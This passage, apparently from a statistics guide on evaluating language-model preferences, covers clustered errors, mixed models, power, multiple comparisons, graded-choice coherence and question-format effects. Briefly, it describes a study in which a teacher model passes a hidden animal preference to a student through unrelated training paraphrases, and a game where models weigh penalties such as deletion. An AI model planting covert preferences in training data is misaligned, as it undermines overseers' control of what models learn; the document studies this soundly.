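| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Prompts affecting models differently | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated answers | 11% | 34% |

A test on a single model has no variance between models, and both prompt rows count as prompt effects. The prompts then account for about 82 per cent of the remaining variance in originality and 31 per cent in the number of ideas. With 25 answers to each prompt, these shares would give design effects of about 21 and 8. A researcher therefore can't use one outcome's intraclass correlation for another, even with the same models and prompts.

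Plain rewordings would probably give much lower figures, because the ten prompts differed in content. One described the model as the most creative person on the planet, and another included an instruction to avoid generic ideas. Four minor variations, including a paraphrase and a version with typing errors, scored about as high on originality as the unaltered prompt. But a small change can affect one outcome and not another, as when an instruction to use no titles or colons reduced the number of ideas without changing originality. For a forced choice, the researcher would have to run a pilot with the actual question.

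### Tests that treat prompts as the sample

Several tests count prompts, instead of answers, as the independent observations. They differ in what they assume and even in the hypothesis they test.

| Method | Null hypothesis | Main assumption | Problem with few prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered standard error | The mean rate is 50% | Prompts are independent, and their average is roughly normal | The standard error tends to be too small |
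| Mixed-effects logistic regression | A typical prompt has a rate of 50% | Prompt effects follow a normal distribution | The fit may fail or miss the clustering |
| Sign test | Prompts lean either way equally often | Prompts are independent | Significance is impossible with five prompts |
| Sign-flip permutation test | Rates are symmetric around 50% | Prompts are independent | Significance is impossible with five prompts |

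All four need prompts that are independent of one another. If the researcher wrote eight basic questions and five rewordings of each, answers to rewordings of the same question may be correlated, so there may be only eight independent units. The two orders of a counterbalanced prompt also count as one unit.

### Clustered standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors into the evaluation of language models from the social sciences. If yᵢ is 1 when answer i is X and 0 otherwise, ȳ is the overall average and n is the number of answers, then

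clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ)

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different answers to the same prompt. If those answers are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. If they always agree, each prompt counts as a single observation.

When every prompt has the same number of answers, the researcher can calculate the standard error without estimating ρ separately. The researcher calculates the choice rate for each prompt, then divides the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of prompts. In the example, the 40 observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 24 points, slightly more than the 22 points for their long-run rates because of sampling noise. Dividing 24 by √40 gives the same standard error of 3.8 points.

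On three benchmarks that Miller tested with Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times the ordinary one. The largest ratio came from a reading test with many questions about each passage. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations for evaluations with repeated answers.

The method becomes unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that about 50 are needed, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters a nominal 5 per cent test gives false positives 8 to 12 per cent of the time. Replacing 1.96 with the larger cut-off from the t distribution, which is 2.02 for 40 prompts, 2.26 for 10 and 2.78 for 5, partly corrects this.

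Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual intervals on simulated data. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which makes averages of large samples roughly normal.) With 100 independent questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time did so 92.5 per cent of the time. In small clustered samples, neither the ordinary nor the clustered interval reached its stated coverage. A Bayesian model with a separate rate for each cluster did:

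rate for prompt t ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

Here θ is the mean rate and d controls how closely the prompts agree. The intraclass correlation is 1/(d + 1), so d = 4 gives a correlation of 0.2.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated harder conditions than the portfolio example. They drew true rates evenly from 0 to 1, and normal intervals perform worst near 0 and 1. The intraclass correlation in their clustered data averaged about 0.6. The ordinary clustered method should come closer to its stated coverage with 40 prompts and a mean near one half, but the Bayesian model is a safer choice with 10 prompts.

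### Mixed-effects logistic regression

A mixed-effects model describes the prompt effects directly. For prompt i,

log-odds of choosing X = β + uᵢ

where β is the tendency shared by all prompts and uᵢ is the effect of prompt i, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero. The test asks whether β is zero. In the example, β would be about 0.26, which is a rate of 56 per cent on a typical prompt, slightly above the average of 55. The z value would again be about 1.3. Researchers can add terms for the order of the options or the kind of rewording, which makes the method useful for larger experiments.

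For a single average, the two methods usually agree. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a linear mixed model gives the same variance as Miller's formula when the correlation between two answers in the same cluster is the same for every pair and every cluster. The results can differ if some prompts produce far more consistent answers than others, so comparing the two results helps to detect this unevenness.

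Mandujano Reyes found that a mixed model fitted to weakly clustered yes-or-no data can estimate the variance between clusters as zero. This failure is serious and easy to overlook, because the software then returns the same result as an analysis that assumes independent answers. In the portfolio example, that result would be a z of 3.2. A researcher should therefore check the estimated variance of the prompt effects before trusting the test.

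A recent dispute about mathematical reasoning shows how much a mixed model can change a conclusion. The GSM-Symbolic study of 2025 took 100 school maths problems and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. Accuracy fell on the variants, and the researchers concluded that language models lack genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the original 25 models. They fitted

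log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × variant + uᵢ

where "variant" is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and uᵢ is the ease of problem i, shared by the original and all its variants.

The fall in accuracy was significant in 8 of the 20 models. After a correction for testing 20 models, it was significant only in phi-2, whose accuracy fell from 60 to 40 per cent. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder even though the change seemed to preserve meaning. Allowing for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of the eight models.

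These results weaken the original claim more than they support the opposite one. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, and a fall that isn't significant in one model may still be real. Each model answered only 100 original problems, so the test had little power to detect a drop of 5 points. The 19 falls also aren't independent evidence, because every model answered the same problems. If some of the originals happened to be easier than their variants, all the models would have done worse on the variants.

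Długosz and colleagues also found that the method of calculating significance affected their results. They began with the Wald test, which divides an estimate by its standard error from a single fit. Some fits did not converge properly, so they switched to a bootstrap, which resamples the 100 problems with replacement and refits the model 2,000 times. The two methods gave different results in 14 of 132 tests, and in 11 of these the effect was significant only under the Wald test. A researcher with a borderline result should also run the bootstrap, resampling whole prompts rather than single answers.

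### Sign and permutation tests

A sign test records only whether the model chose X in most of its answers to each prompt. If prompts are equally likely to favour either option, the number that favour X follows the same distribution as the number of heads in 40 coin tosses. In the portfolio example, about 24 of the 40 prompts would favour X, which gives a p-value of 0.27. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from an even split if the null hypothesis is true. At least 27 of the 40 prompts would have to favour X for the result to be significant.

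The sign test ignores how strongly the model favours an option on each prompt, so it does not test the mean. Suppose the model picks X in 44 per cent of answers on 30 prompts and 88 per cent on the other 10. The average is 55 per cent in favour of X, but the model favours the other option on three-quarters of the prompts, and the sign test shows a significant tendency towards that option (p = 0.002). A researcher who cares about the total number of choices needs the mean, while one who wants to know how a typical wording affects the model may prefer the sign test.

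A sign-flip permutation test does use the size of each lean. The researcher subtracts 50 from each prompt's choice rate, randomly reverses the sign of each difference, and recalculates the average. Repeating this 10,000 times shows what averages would arise if each prompt were equally likely to lean the same distance the other way. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one. In the example, the p-value would be about 0.2.

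The test assumes that the rates are symmetric around 50 per cent under the null hypothesis. Random assignment can justify this assumption. Suppose the researcher tosses a coin for each prompt to decide which portfolio is labelled "A", and keeps that arrangement for all 25 answers. If the model ignores the portfolios, the opposite toss would have produced the same letters but an equally strong lean towards the other portfolio, which is equivalent to flipping the sign. This version tests the stronger hypothesis that the portfolios' content has no effect on the answers to any prompt.

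Neither test needs a normal distribution, but both need enough prompts. With five prompts, the most extreme result is that all five lean the same way. This happens by chance 2 times in 32, a p-value of 0.06, so collecting more answers per prompt cannot make the result significant at the 0.05 level. The researcher must also flip the signs of all of a prompt's answers together, because flipping them separately would treat them as independent.

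### Why a smaller shift can be significant

Two results in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* show how variation between questions affects significance. The researchers tested whether a model can pass on a preference through training data that doesn't mention it. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, and trained a "student" model on the paraphrases. They then compared the student's favourite animals with those of a student whose teacher had no such instruction. Each student answered 50 questions about favourite animals, 200 times per question.

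| | Wolf | Owl |
|---|---|---|
| Choice rate, neutral teacher | 3.4% | 13.4% |
| Choice rate, animal-loving teacher | 5.5% | 16.9% |
| Shift (points) | +2.1 | +3.6 |
| 95% confidence interval | +0.3 to +4.0 | −1.1 to +8.2 |
| p-value | 0.026 | 0.131 |

The larger shift was not significant because it varied more from question to question. The study calculated the difference between the students on each question and ran a t-test on the 50 differences. The confidence intervals imply that these differences had a standard deviation of about 7 points for the wolf and 17 for the owl.

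More answers to the same questions would hardly have helped. With 200 answers per student, sampling noise contributes a standard deviation of no more than about 4 points to the owl differences, so nearly all the spread comes from the questions. An analysis that treated each student's 10,000 answers as independent would have given a z of about 7 for both animals and would not have distinguished between them. The study would have needed about 170 questions to detect a 3.6-point shift 80 per cent of the time with this much variation between questions.

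The owl result is inconclusive because the interval includes a shift of 8 points. The wolf result is also weaker than it looks, because the study tested five animals and the p-value of 0.026 only just passes the usual threshold for a single test.

### Sample size and power

Power is the probability that a test will detect a tendency of a given size. For 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level, the number of independent choices needed is

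n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

where d is the distance of the true rate from one half. The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Halving the distance quadruples the number of choices. The right-hand columns of the table allow for an intraclass correlation of 0.2 with 25 answers to each prompt.

| True average | Independent choices | Clustered answers | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
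| 60% | 200 | 1,100 | 46 |
| 55% | 780 | 4,600 | 180 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 28,500 | 1,140 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 114,000 | 4,550 |

The experiment with 40 prompts was too small. If the true average is 55 per cent, it would produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time, and its power reaches 80 per cent only if the true average is about 61 per cent or more. The observed average has to reach about 57.5 per cent to be significant, so a researcher who published only significant results would always overstate a preference of 55 per cent.

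Miller gives a similar formula for comparing two models. In one example with 198 questions, collecting 10 answers per question instead of 1 reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6 points.

### When a tilt is too small to matter

With a large enough sample, almost any deviation from 50 per cent is statistically significant. With a million independent choices, the standard error is 0.05 percentage points, so an average of 50.1 per cent differs significantly from chance. Few sets of prompts are balanced that precisely. One ambiguous wording among hundreds could move the average by a tenth of a percentage point, and the test would detect that shift as readily as one caused by a preference.

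A significance test does not identify the cause of a larger shift either. In the animal study, training on a neutral teacher's paraphrases raised the choice rate for eagles from 13.6 to 18.9 per cent (p = 0.002), although nobody had told that teacher to love eagles. The researchers could separate this side effect from the effect of a teacher told to love eagles only because they had included the neutral student.

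Before collecting data, a researcher should decide on the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest tilt that would matter for their purpose. An auditor of a system that makes millions of decisions might choose half a point. Someone studying whether a model has a recognisable attitude to risk might choose 5 points.

An equivalence test can then show that any tilt is smaller than the smallest effect of interest. If that effect is 2 points, the researcher tests two hypotheses, that the true average is 48 per cent or lower and that it is 52 per cent or higher. If the researcher can reject both at the 5 per cent level, they can conclude that the average is within 2 points of one half. This is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval falls entirely between 48 and 52 per cent.

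| Data | Average | z | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 prompts, 25 answers each | 55.0% | 1.3 | 48.7 to 61.3 | Undecided |
| 1,000 independent choices | 55.0% | 3.2 | 52.4 to 57.6 | A tilt large enough to matter |
| 1,000 independent choices | 50.5% | 0.3 | 47.9 to 53.1 | Undecided |
| 10,000 independent choices | 50.5% | 1.0 | 49.7 to 51.3 | Any tilt is too small to matter |
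| 40,000 independent choices | 50.6% | 2.4 | 50.2 to 51.0 | A real tilt, but too small to matter |

The third and fourth rows have the same average, and neither differs significantly from chance, but only the fourth is evidence that the model is close to even. An equivalence test can show this, but with a margin of 2 points it needs about 5,400 independent choices for 80 per cent power, even if the true average is exactly 50 per cent. Passing the test establishes only that the average is near one half, so a model that always answers "A" would pass too.

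### Correcting for many comparisons

Researchers usually test more than one pair of options. If a model is indifferent between the options in each of 20 pairs and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The chance is usually lower when the tests are correlated. When Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models that answered the same questions, at least one of the six comparisons between them was significant 19 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for independent tests.

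The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 tests, each p-value has to be 0.0025 or lower. In the same simulation, the correction lowered the rate of false positives to 4 per cent. Holm's method controls the same risk but misses fewer real effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

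Of the five animals in the training study, dolphin (p < 0.001), eagle (p < 0.001) and elephant (p = 0.002) remain significant after correction. Wolf does not, because its p-value of 0.026 is just above the next threshold of 0.05/2, or 0.025. In Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six real models on 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 afterwards.

Correction also increases the amount of data needed to detect weak preferences. With 20 pairs and a Bonferroni correction, a researcher needs about 1,500 independent choices per pair to detect a rate of 55 per cent, roughly twice the number for a single test. The number of comparisons corrected for should include every analysis the researcher tried. Someone who tests five sets of wordings and reports the one that reached significance has made five comparisons, even if the paper mentions only one. Naming the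 main comparison in advance avoids much of the need for extra data, and if the options form a graded series, a single test for a trend can replace many separate tests.

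## Strict ordering and overall trend in graded choices

In a graded series, a researcher improves one option step by step, keeps the alternative fixed, and checks whether the model chooses the improving option more often. A strict standard requires that the choice rate never fall from one step to the next, while a statistical standard requires only a statistically significant upward trend overall. Ajayi and colleagues applied both to the same choices and found that, on average, 59.5 per cent of the series met the strict standard and 77.2 per cent met the statistical one.

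The experiment tested the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that larger models have more coherent preferences. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version of A to A itself, it should also prefer the improved version to B. If it chooses B instead, its preferences are circular.

### Ladders of seven tiers

Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' dataset and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. They call the resulting seven tiers a ladder. In one of their examples, tier 4 is the original outcome, "A human is happy for ten minutes." Tier 1 is a faint flicker of contentment, and tier 7 is happiness more intense than any the person has felt before.

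GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders. A ladder passed the first two checks if GPT-5.5 picked the better of two tiers at least 95 per cent of the time and put all seven tiers in the right order. GPT-5.5 also looked for steps that changed something besides the intended property. Under this lenient third check, a ladder failed only if at least four of its six steps were clearly faulty. GPT-5.5 judged all six steps clean in only 9 of the 146 ladders, but 100 passed all three checks.

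Each tested model compared every tier with 30 fixed statements on other subjects, such as one alligator being saved from death. Each pair had 20 trials, 10 in each order, at a temperature of 0. The seven choice rates for each ladder and fixed statement form a curve, so each model produced 3,000 curves from about 420,000 answers.

Twelve of the 16 configurations came from running six models with reasoning on and off: GPT-5.4 in three sizes, Opus 4.6, Nemotron-3-Super and GLM-4.5 Hybrid. The other four were Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3B, Mistral Small and the GLM-4.5 base model, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant.

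### Four measures of the same choices

Suppose a model compares one ladder with the alligator and produces this curve.

| Tier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice rate | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 45% | 80% | 90% |
| Isotonic fit | 10% | 20% | 35% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 80% | 90% |

Strict monotonicity requires every rate to be at least as high as the one before. This curve fails because the rate drops from 50 to 45 per cent at tier 5, a difference of one answer in 20.

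Isotonic regression finds the curve that never falls and has the smallest sum of squared differences from the data. *Pool adjacent violators*, the standard algorithm described in *Causal isotonic regression* (2018), replaces neighbouring values that are in the wrong order with their average. Here it changes only tiers 4 and 5, and the fit explains 99.8 per cent of the variance in the rates (R² = 0.998). Ajayi and colleagues also fit a curve that never rises and report the higher R², so a model that preferred the tiers in exactly the reverse order would score 1.

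The Jonckheere–Terpstra test checks for an upward trend in the individual answers. It compares every pair of trials from different tiers and counts those in which the model chose the ladder statement in one trial but not the other. In the example, the model chose the higher-tier statement in 3,677 of these pairs and the lower-tier statement in 717. If the tier made no difference, the two counts would be about equal. The result is more than six standard errors from chance, so the curve passes this test even though it failed the strict one.

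The fourth measure asks whether the tier helps to predict choices that the statistical model has not seen. For each ladder, Ajayi and colleagues fitted

log-odds of choosing the ladder statement = α + β(t − 4) + γ_c

to 80 per cent of the pairs. Here t is the tier, β is the effect of moving up one tier, and γ_c allows for the fact that some fixed statements are harder to beat than others. Fitted to the example curve alone, β would be about 0.65, so each tier would nearly double the odds.

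They then predicted the choices in the remaining pairs and scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a trial in which the model chose the ladder statement receives a higher prediction than one in which it did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They also shuffled the tier labels 200 times and refitted the equation each time, because the fixed statements alone can predict many choices. The average AUC was 0.918 with the true tiers and 0.664 with shuffled ones. After correction for multiple tests, the tier improved prediction significantly on 95.1 per cent of ladders.

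### How far the two standards disagree

The table gives the percentage of curves that met each standard.

| Model | Ordered, reasoning off | Ordered, reasoning on | Trend, reasoning off | Trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
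| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GLM-4.5 base | 10.1 | – | 87.4 | – |

Only 10.1 per cent of the base model's curves were strictly ordered, the lowest figure of any model, yet the tier predicted its choices on 99 per cent of ladders, the highest. Ajayi and colleagues take this as support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many possible characters, from which later training selects.

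A difference in scoring may explain much of the low figure. Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model by log-probability. If its choice rates are probabilities rather than counts of answers, two tiers will almost never have exactly the same rate, and even a dip of 0.01 percentage points breaks the order. The other models often give the same answer at neighbouring tiers, and a tie counts as ordered. A significant upward trend appeared in 87.4 per cent of the base model's curves, so a strong trend in the wrong direction, which Ajayi and colleagues suggest in an appendix, cannot be the main reason for the low figure.

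*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) found a similar gap with a different task. Models played a game in which the highest-scoring move carried a penalty, such as deletion or a loss of computing power, on a scale from 0 to 10. In another version, a lower-scoring move earned free time. The strength of the penalty or reward significantly affected choices in 23 of 48 combinations of model and stimulus. Only 5 met a stricter definition of coherence that also depended on the size of the effect and how cleanly the model switched moves.

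### The case that the reversals are incoherence

Ajayi and colleagues argue that the reversals are real failures of coherence, partly because the models picked the better tier 97.3 per cent of the time in forced choices between two tiers of the same ladder. A model seems inconsistent if it picks tier 5 over tier 4 in a direct comparison, but picks tier 4 more often than tier 5 when each is paired with the alligator.

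However, the 97.3 per cent counts single answers, while the 59.5 per cent requires all six steps of a curve to be in order. If each step had the same independent chance of being in order, that chance would have to be about 92 per cent for 59.5 per cent of whole curves to be in order. Direct comparisons also score much lower under an all-or-nothing standard, with models getting all 42 comparisons right on only 817 of 1,500 ladders, or 54 per cent. Direct comparisons still appear more reliable, but by a much smaller margin than the gap between 97.3 and 59.5 per cent.

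They also point out that the models' choices were decisive, with most rates near 0 or 100 per cent. At temperature 0, even a slight lead decides the choice, so these rates reveal little about how strong the preferences were. But a rate near 0 or 100 shows that the model chose the same option in both orders, so its preference was at least stronger than any position bias.

They also argue that random error would affect all subjects equally, whereas the reversals clustered by subject. With reasoning off, 38 per cent of curves about personal freedom and 40 per cent of those about religion were ordered, compared with 68 per cent for life and species. With reasoning on, the figures were 39, 43 and 89 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements about religion and freedom found in their training data.

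But only one ladder was about religion, while three were about personal freedom and four about life and species. One badly worded tier could lower the whole score for religion, because the same seven sentences appear in all 30 of its curves. Random error would also cause more reversals on ladders whose tiers have less effect on the choice.

### How many reversals noise would cause

The next table shows how often a curve would meet each standard if the 20 trials at each tier were independent.

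| True choice rates, tiers 1 to 7 | Strictly ordered | Significant upward trend |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 80, 90% | 42% | Over 99% |
| 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65% | 4% | 77% |
| 50% at every tier | 0.2% | 5% |
| 100% at every tier | 100% | 0% |

Even a model whose true rate climbs steadily from 10 to 90 per cent would show at least one reversal 58 per cent of the time. A model with a gentler slope would almost always fail the strict test, for much the same reason that a weak preference fails a test of perfect consistency. The trend test would usually still detect the slope.

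This objection is much weaker at temperature 0, because the ten trials in each order are nearly copies of one answer. Repeating the experiment would mostly reproduce the same reversals.

The objection still applies to four of the reasoning runs. Ajayi and colleagues list a temperature of 0 for every configuration, but according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, these models accept a temperature setting only when reasoning is off. Anthropic's *Thinking* gives the same restriction for Opus 4.6. These runs therefore probably had some sampling noise. But all four had more ordered curves than the same models without reasoning, whereas extra noise would make the curves less ordered.

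Temperature 0 also makes the trend test find trends too easily, because the test treats repeated answers to the same prompt as independent evidence. Suppose a model always chooses the alligator, except at tier 7 when the ladder statement comes first. Ten of its 140 answers then favour the ladder statement, all at tier 7, and the test gives a p-value below one in a million. But the 140 answers come from only 14 different prompts, and the model changed its answer on one of them. The chance of that prompt being at tier 7 is 2 in 14. The figure of 77.2 per cent is therefore probably too high. The held-out test avoids this problem because it keeps all 20 answers to a pair together when it shuffles the tiers. It therefore gives better evidence that the models respond to the ladders.

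### One wording per tier

Temperature 0 removes sampling noise but not prompt effects. Ajayi and colleagues swapped the order of the options, but they gave each tier only one wording, so changing the tier also changes the sentence. When GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared the happiness ladder with the alligator, its choice rate fell between tiers 3 and 4 and again between tiers 6 and 7. Tier 3 has 22 words and tier 4 has 7, so the model may have valued ordinary happiness less than mild happiness, or it may have favoured the more detailed description.

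In every ladder, tier 4 is the original sentence and Opus 4.6 wrote the other six. If reversals clustered around tier 4 across many ladders, the likely cause would be the difference in style between the original sentences and the ones Opus 4.6 wrote.

Temperature 0 can also turn a tiny effect of wording into a complete reversal. Suppose a model's log-odds of choosing the ladder statement are 0.05 at tier 3 and −0.05 at tier 4, with no position bias. The model would choose that statement 51 per cent of the time at tier 3 and 49 per cent at tier 4 if the temperature were 1, but 100 and 0 per cent of the time if it were 0.

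Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, separate the two effects by writing several versions of each step. They tested nine models as agents in three dilemmas. In one, an agent monitoring a factory must decide whether to stop a chemical leak without waiting for legal review, and the leak ranges from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a nearby school. They wrote five paraphrases, combined each with all five severity levels, and collected 100 answers to every combination at temperature 0.7.

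They average over the paraphrases at each level and check whether the averages move in one direction. Each average covers 500 answers, so its sampling error is at most about 2 percentage points. A paraphrase that makes the model more likely to act at every level doesn't disturb the order, because all five levels include it. This matters because rewording alone shifted the choice rate by up to 99 points at a single level. If rewording had even a fraction of that effect on the ladders, it could cause many of the reversals that Ajayi and colleagues found.

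### Flat curves count as ordered

A flat curve passes the strict test because it never falls. A model that always chooses the ladder statement, whatever the tier, therefore passes every time, as does a model with a position lock, whose choice rate is 50 per cent at all seven tiers.

With reasoning on, Opus 4.6 had the highest share of ordered curves (80.1 per cent) but the lowest share with a significant trend (58.0 per cent), so at least 22 per cent of its curves were ordered without a significant trend. Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curves as notably flat. Its choices were also unusually easy to predict with the tiers shuffled (an AUC of 0.757, against an average of 0.664), so the fixed statement determined many of them regardless of tier.

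Configurations with a larger share of strictly ordered curves tended to have a smaller share of significant trends (correlation about −0.54 across the 16 configurations). A high score for strict ordering may therefore partly reflect a lack of response to the tiers.

A flat curve can reflect a strong preference rather than a fault. A model that cares more about saving an alligator's life than about ten minutes of anyone's happiness should choose the alligator at all seven tiers. Opus 4.6 also ranked the tiers correctly in over 98 per cent of direct comparisons, so it could tell them apart. But a flat curve doesn't show whether the model's choices would follow the tiers if the decision were closer. Researchers can get more informative curves by choosing fixed statements that lose to the top tier and beat the bottom one. Reporting the strict score separately for curves that change would also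 help.

Libert and colleagues accept flat series too, but they add a check that a model cannot pass by ignoring the facts. In one version of the chemical leak, the manager gives permission to intervene, and in another, new information removes the need to act. A model fails if it intervenes in both versions or in neither.

### Reasoning and model size

Reasoning increased the share of ordered curves in GPT-5.4 by 32.9 percentage points for Nano, 20.2 for Mini and 17.3 for the standard model. With reasoning, 58.2 per cent of Nano's curves were ordered, a higher share than either larger model achieved without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size.

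The other three models with both settings give much weaker support. Reasoning added 4.1 points for Opus 4.6 and 2.1 for Nemotron but subtracted 8.8 for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a separate study in which extra reasoning substantially improved models' compliance with the axioms of expected utility theory. The benefit may therefore extend beyond GPT-5.4, but the ladders alone don't establish this.

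Part of the gain may also come from flatter curves, because the share with a significant trend fell in all six models when reasoning was on. Held-out prediction helps test this explanation. The gap between the AUC with true tiers and with shuffled tiers grew from 0.239 to 0.264 for Nano and from 0.184 to 0.222 for the standard model, so reasoning seems to have made these two models' choices follow the tiers more closely. For Mini, the gap shrank slightly, from 0.258 to 0.249.

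Model size had no consistent effect on strict ordering. Mini did better than both Nano and the standard model, with or without reasoning. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.0 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for the standard GPT-5.4 without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent. They did not test this, and three sizes of one model family are too few to rule out a general benefit from scale.

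Whether larger models appear more coherent also depends on the measure. In direct comparisons between tiers, accuracy without reasoning rose with size, from 95.8 per cent for Nano to 98.4 for Mini and 99.0 for the standard model, and the order was the same with reasoning. The results for strict ordering do not fit this pattern.

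## What changes when the question format changes

An average over a hundred wordings of a forced choice describes how a model answers forced choices. The same model may respond differently on a rating scale, or when the question has a neutral answer. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion-survey questions and changed only the layout. They listed the four answers in ascending or descending order, and asked for either the number of an answer or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose residents had answered the same questions.

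The comparison with countries makes the shifts look more dramatic than they are. A country's figure is an average over many people, but a single answer on a four-point scale can move only in steps of 0.333. A model that moved one step on a third of the questions would have an average shift of about 0.11.

Reversing a list of answers is a prompt transformation, so a researcher can average over it, but other changes replace the whole method of eliciting a preference. In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Models either compared two letters on one scale or rated each letter separately. The two methods gave significantly different results on three of the six cultural dimensions.

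Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, found a larger difference of the same kind. They tested ten open-weight models for social bias, either by asking about one option at a time or by making the model choose between two. On one set of sentences about gender, the choice rates for stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences differed by 51 to 82 percentage points in direct comparisons, but by 2 to 16 points when the models judged one sentence at a time. For some models and tests they also tried 54 wordings, and the gap in direct comparisons varied less between wordings when the models reasoned step by step. A researcher who averaged over those wordings would have reported a large and stable bias, but would have found a small one by asking about one sentence at a time.

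The two formats can give different results even if the model's leaning is the same in both. Suppose a model is asked separately whether a school should hire Mary and whether it should hire James, and the log-odds of a "yes" are 2.0 for Mary and 2.4 for James. The model then says "yes" to Mary 88 per cent of the time and to James 92 per cent, a gap of 4 percentage points. If it must choose between them and the 0.4 difference in log-odds carries over, it picks James 60 per cent of the time and Mary 40 per cent, a gap of 20 points.

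Averaging over more wordings cannot remove an error that comes from the question format. Suppose a researcher can express every format's result as a choice rate, and these rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between formats. Suppose also that the wordings vary as much as the four invented portfolio questions did.

| Design | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 format, 100 wordings, 4 answers each | 10.3 points |
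| 1 format, unlimited wordings and answers | 10.0 points |
| 5 formats, 20 wordings of each, 4 answers each | 5.2 points |

The first and third designs use the same number of answers. The error in the first would have been 2.6 points if the researcher had wanted to know only about that format.

### Adding a neutral answer

Mazeika and colleagues had inferred from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, using every pair of 11 countries. They asked about each pair three times in each order, for 330 answers per format. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the midpoint every time, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it ranked some countries above others. A fixed preference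 for the first or second option cannot explain that ranking, because each country appeared equally often in both positions.

Khan and colleagues conclude that forced choices produced the apparent bias, and that such answers do not reveal a stable preference in the model. They averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility curves to binary choices, so their figures are not directly comparable. The forced-choice format still reproduced the broad finding that GPT-4o treats the countries unequally.

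Both results can hold if the forced-choice tilt is a weak preference. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe a model that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 for judges who may declare a tie. A judge whose perception is not sharp enough to detect a small difference reports one only if it exceeds a threshold. With m as the preference for option X in log-odds and τ as the threshold,

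log-odds of choosing X = m − τ

log-odds of choosing the other option = −m − τ

and the rest of the probability goes to "no preference". A forced choice corresponds to a threshold of zero. The table uses m = 0.4.

| Threshold τ | Chooses X | No preference | Chooses the other | X's share of the choices made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forced choice) | 60% | – | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 17% | 75% | 8% | 67% |
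| 4 | 2.7% | 96.1% | 1.2% | 69% |
| 7 | 0.14% | 99.8% | 0.06% | 69% |

With a threshold of 7, all 330 independent answers would be "no preference" about half the time, even though the model picks X in 60 per cent of forced choices.

However, the neutral answers show only that the threshold is large compared with the preference, not that the preference is weak. For example, a model with m = 3 picks X 95 per cent of the time when forced to choose, but with a threshold of 10 it would still have about a 74 per cent chance of answering neutrally all 330 times.

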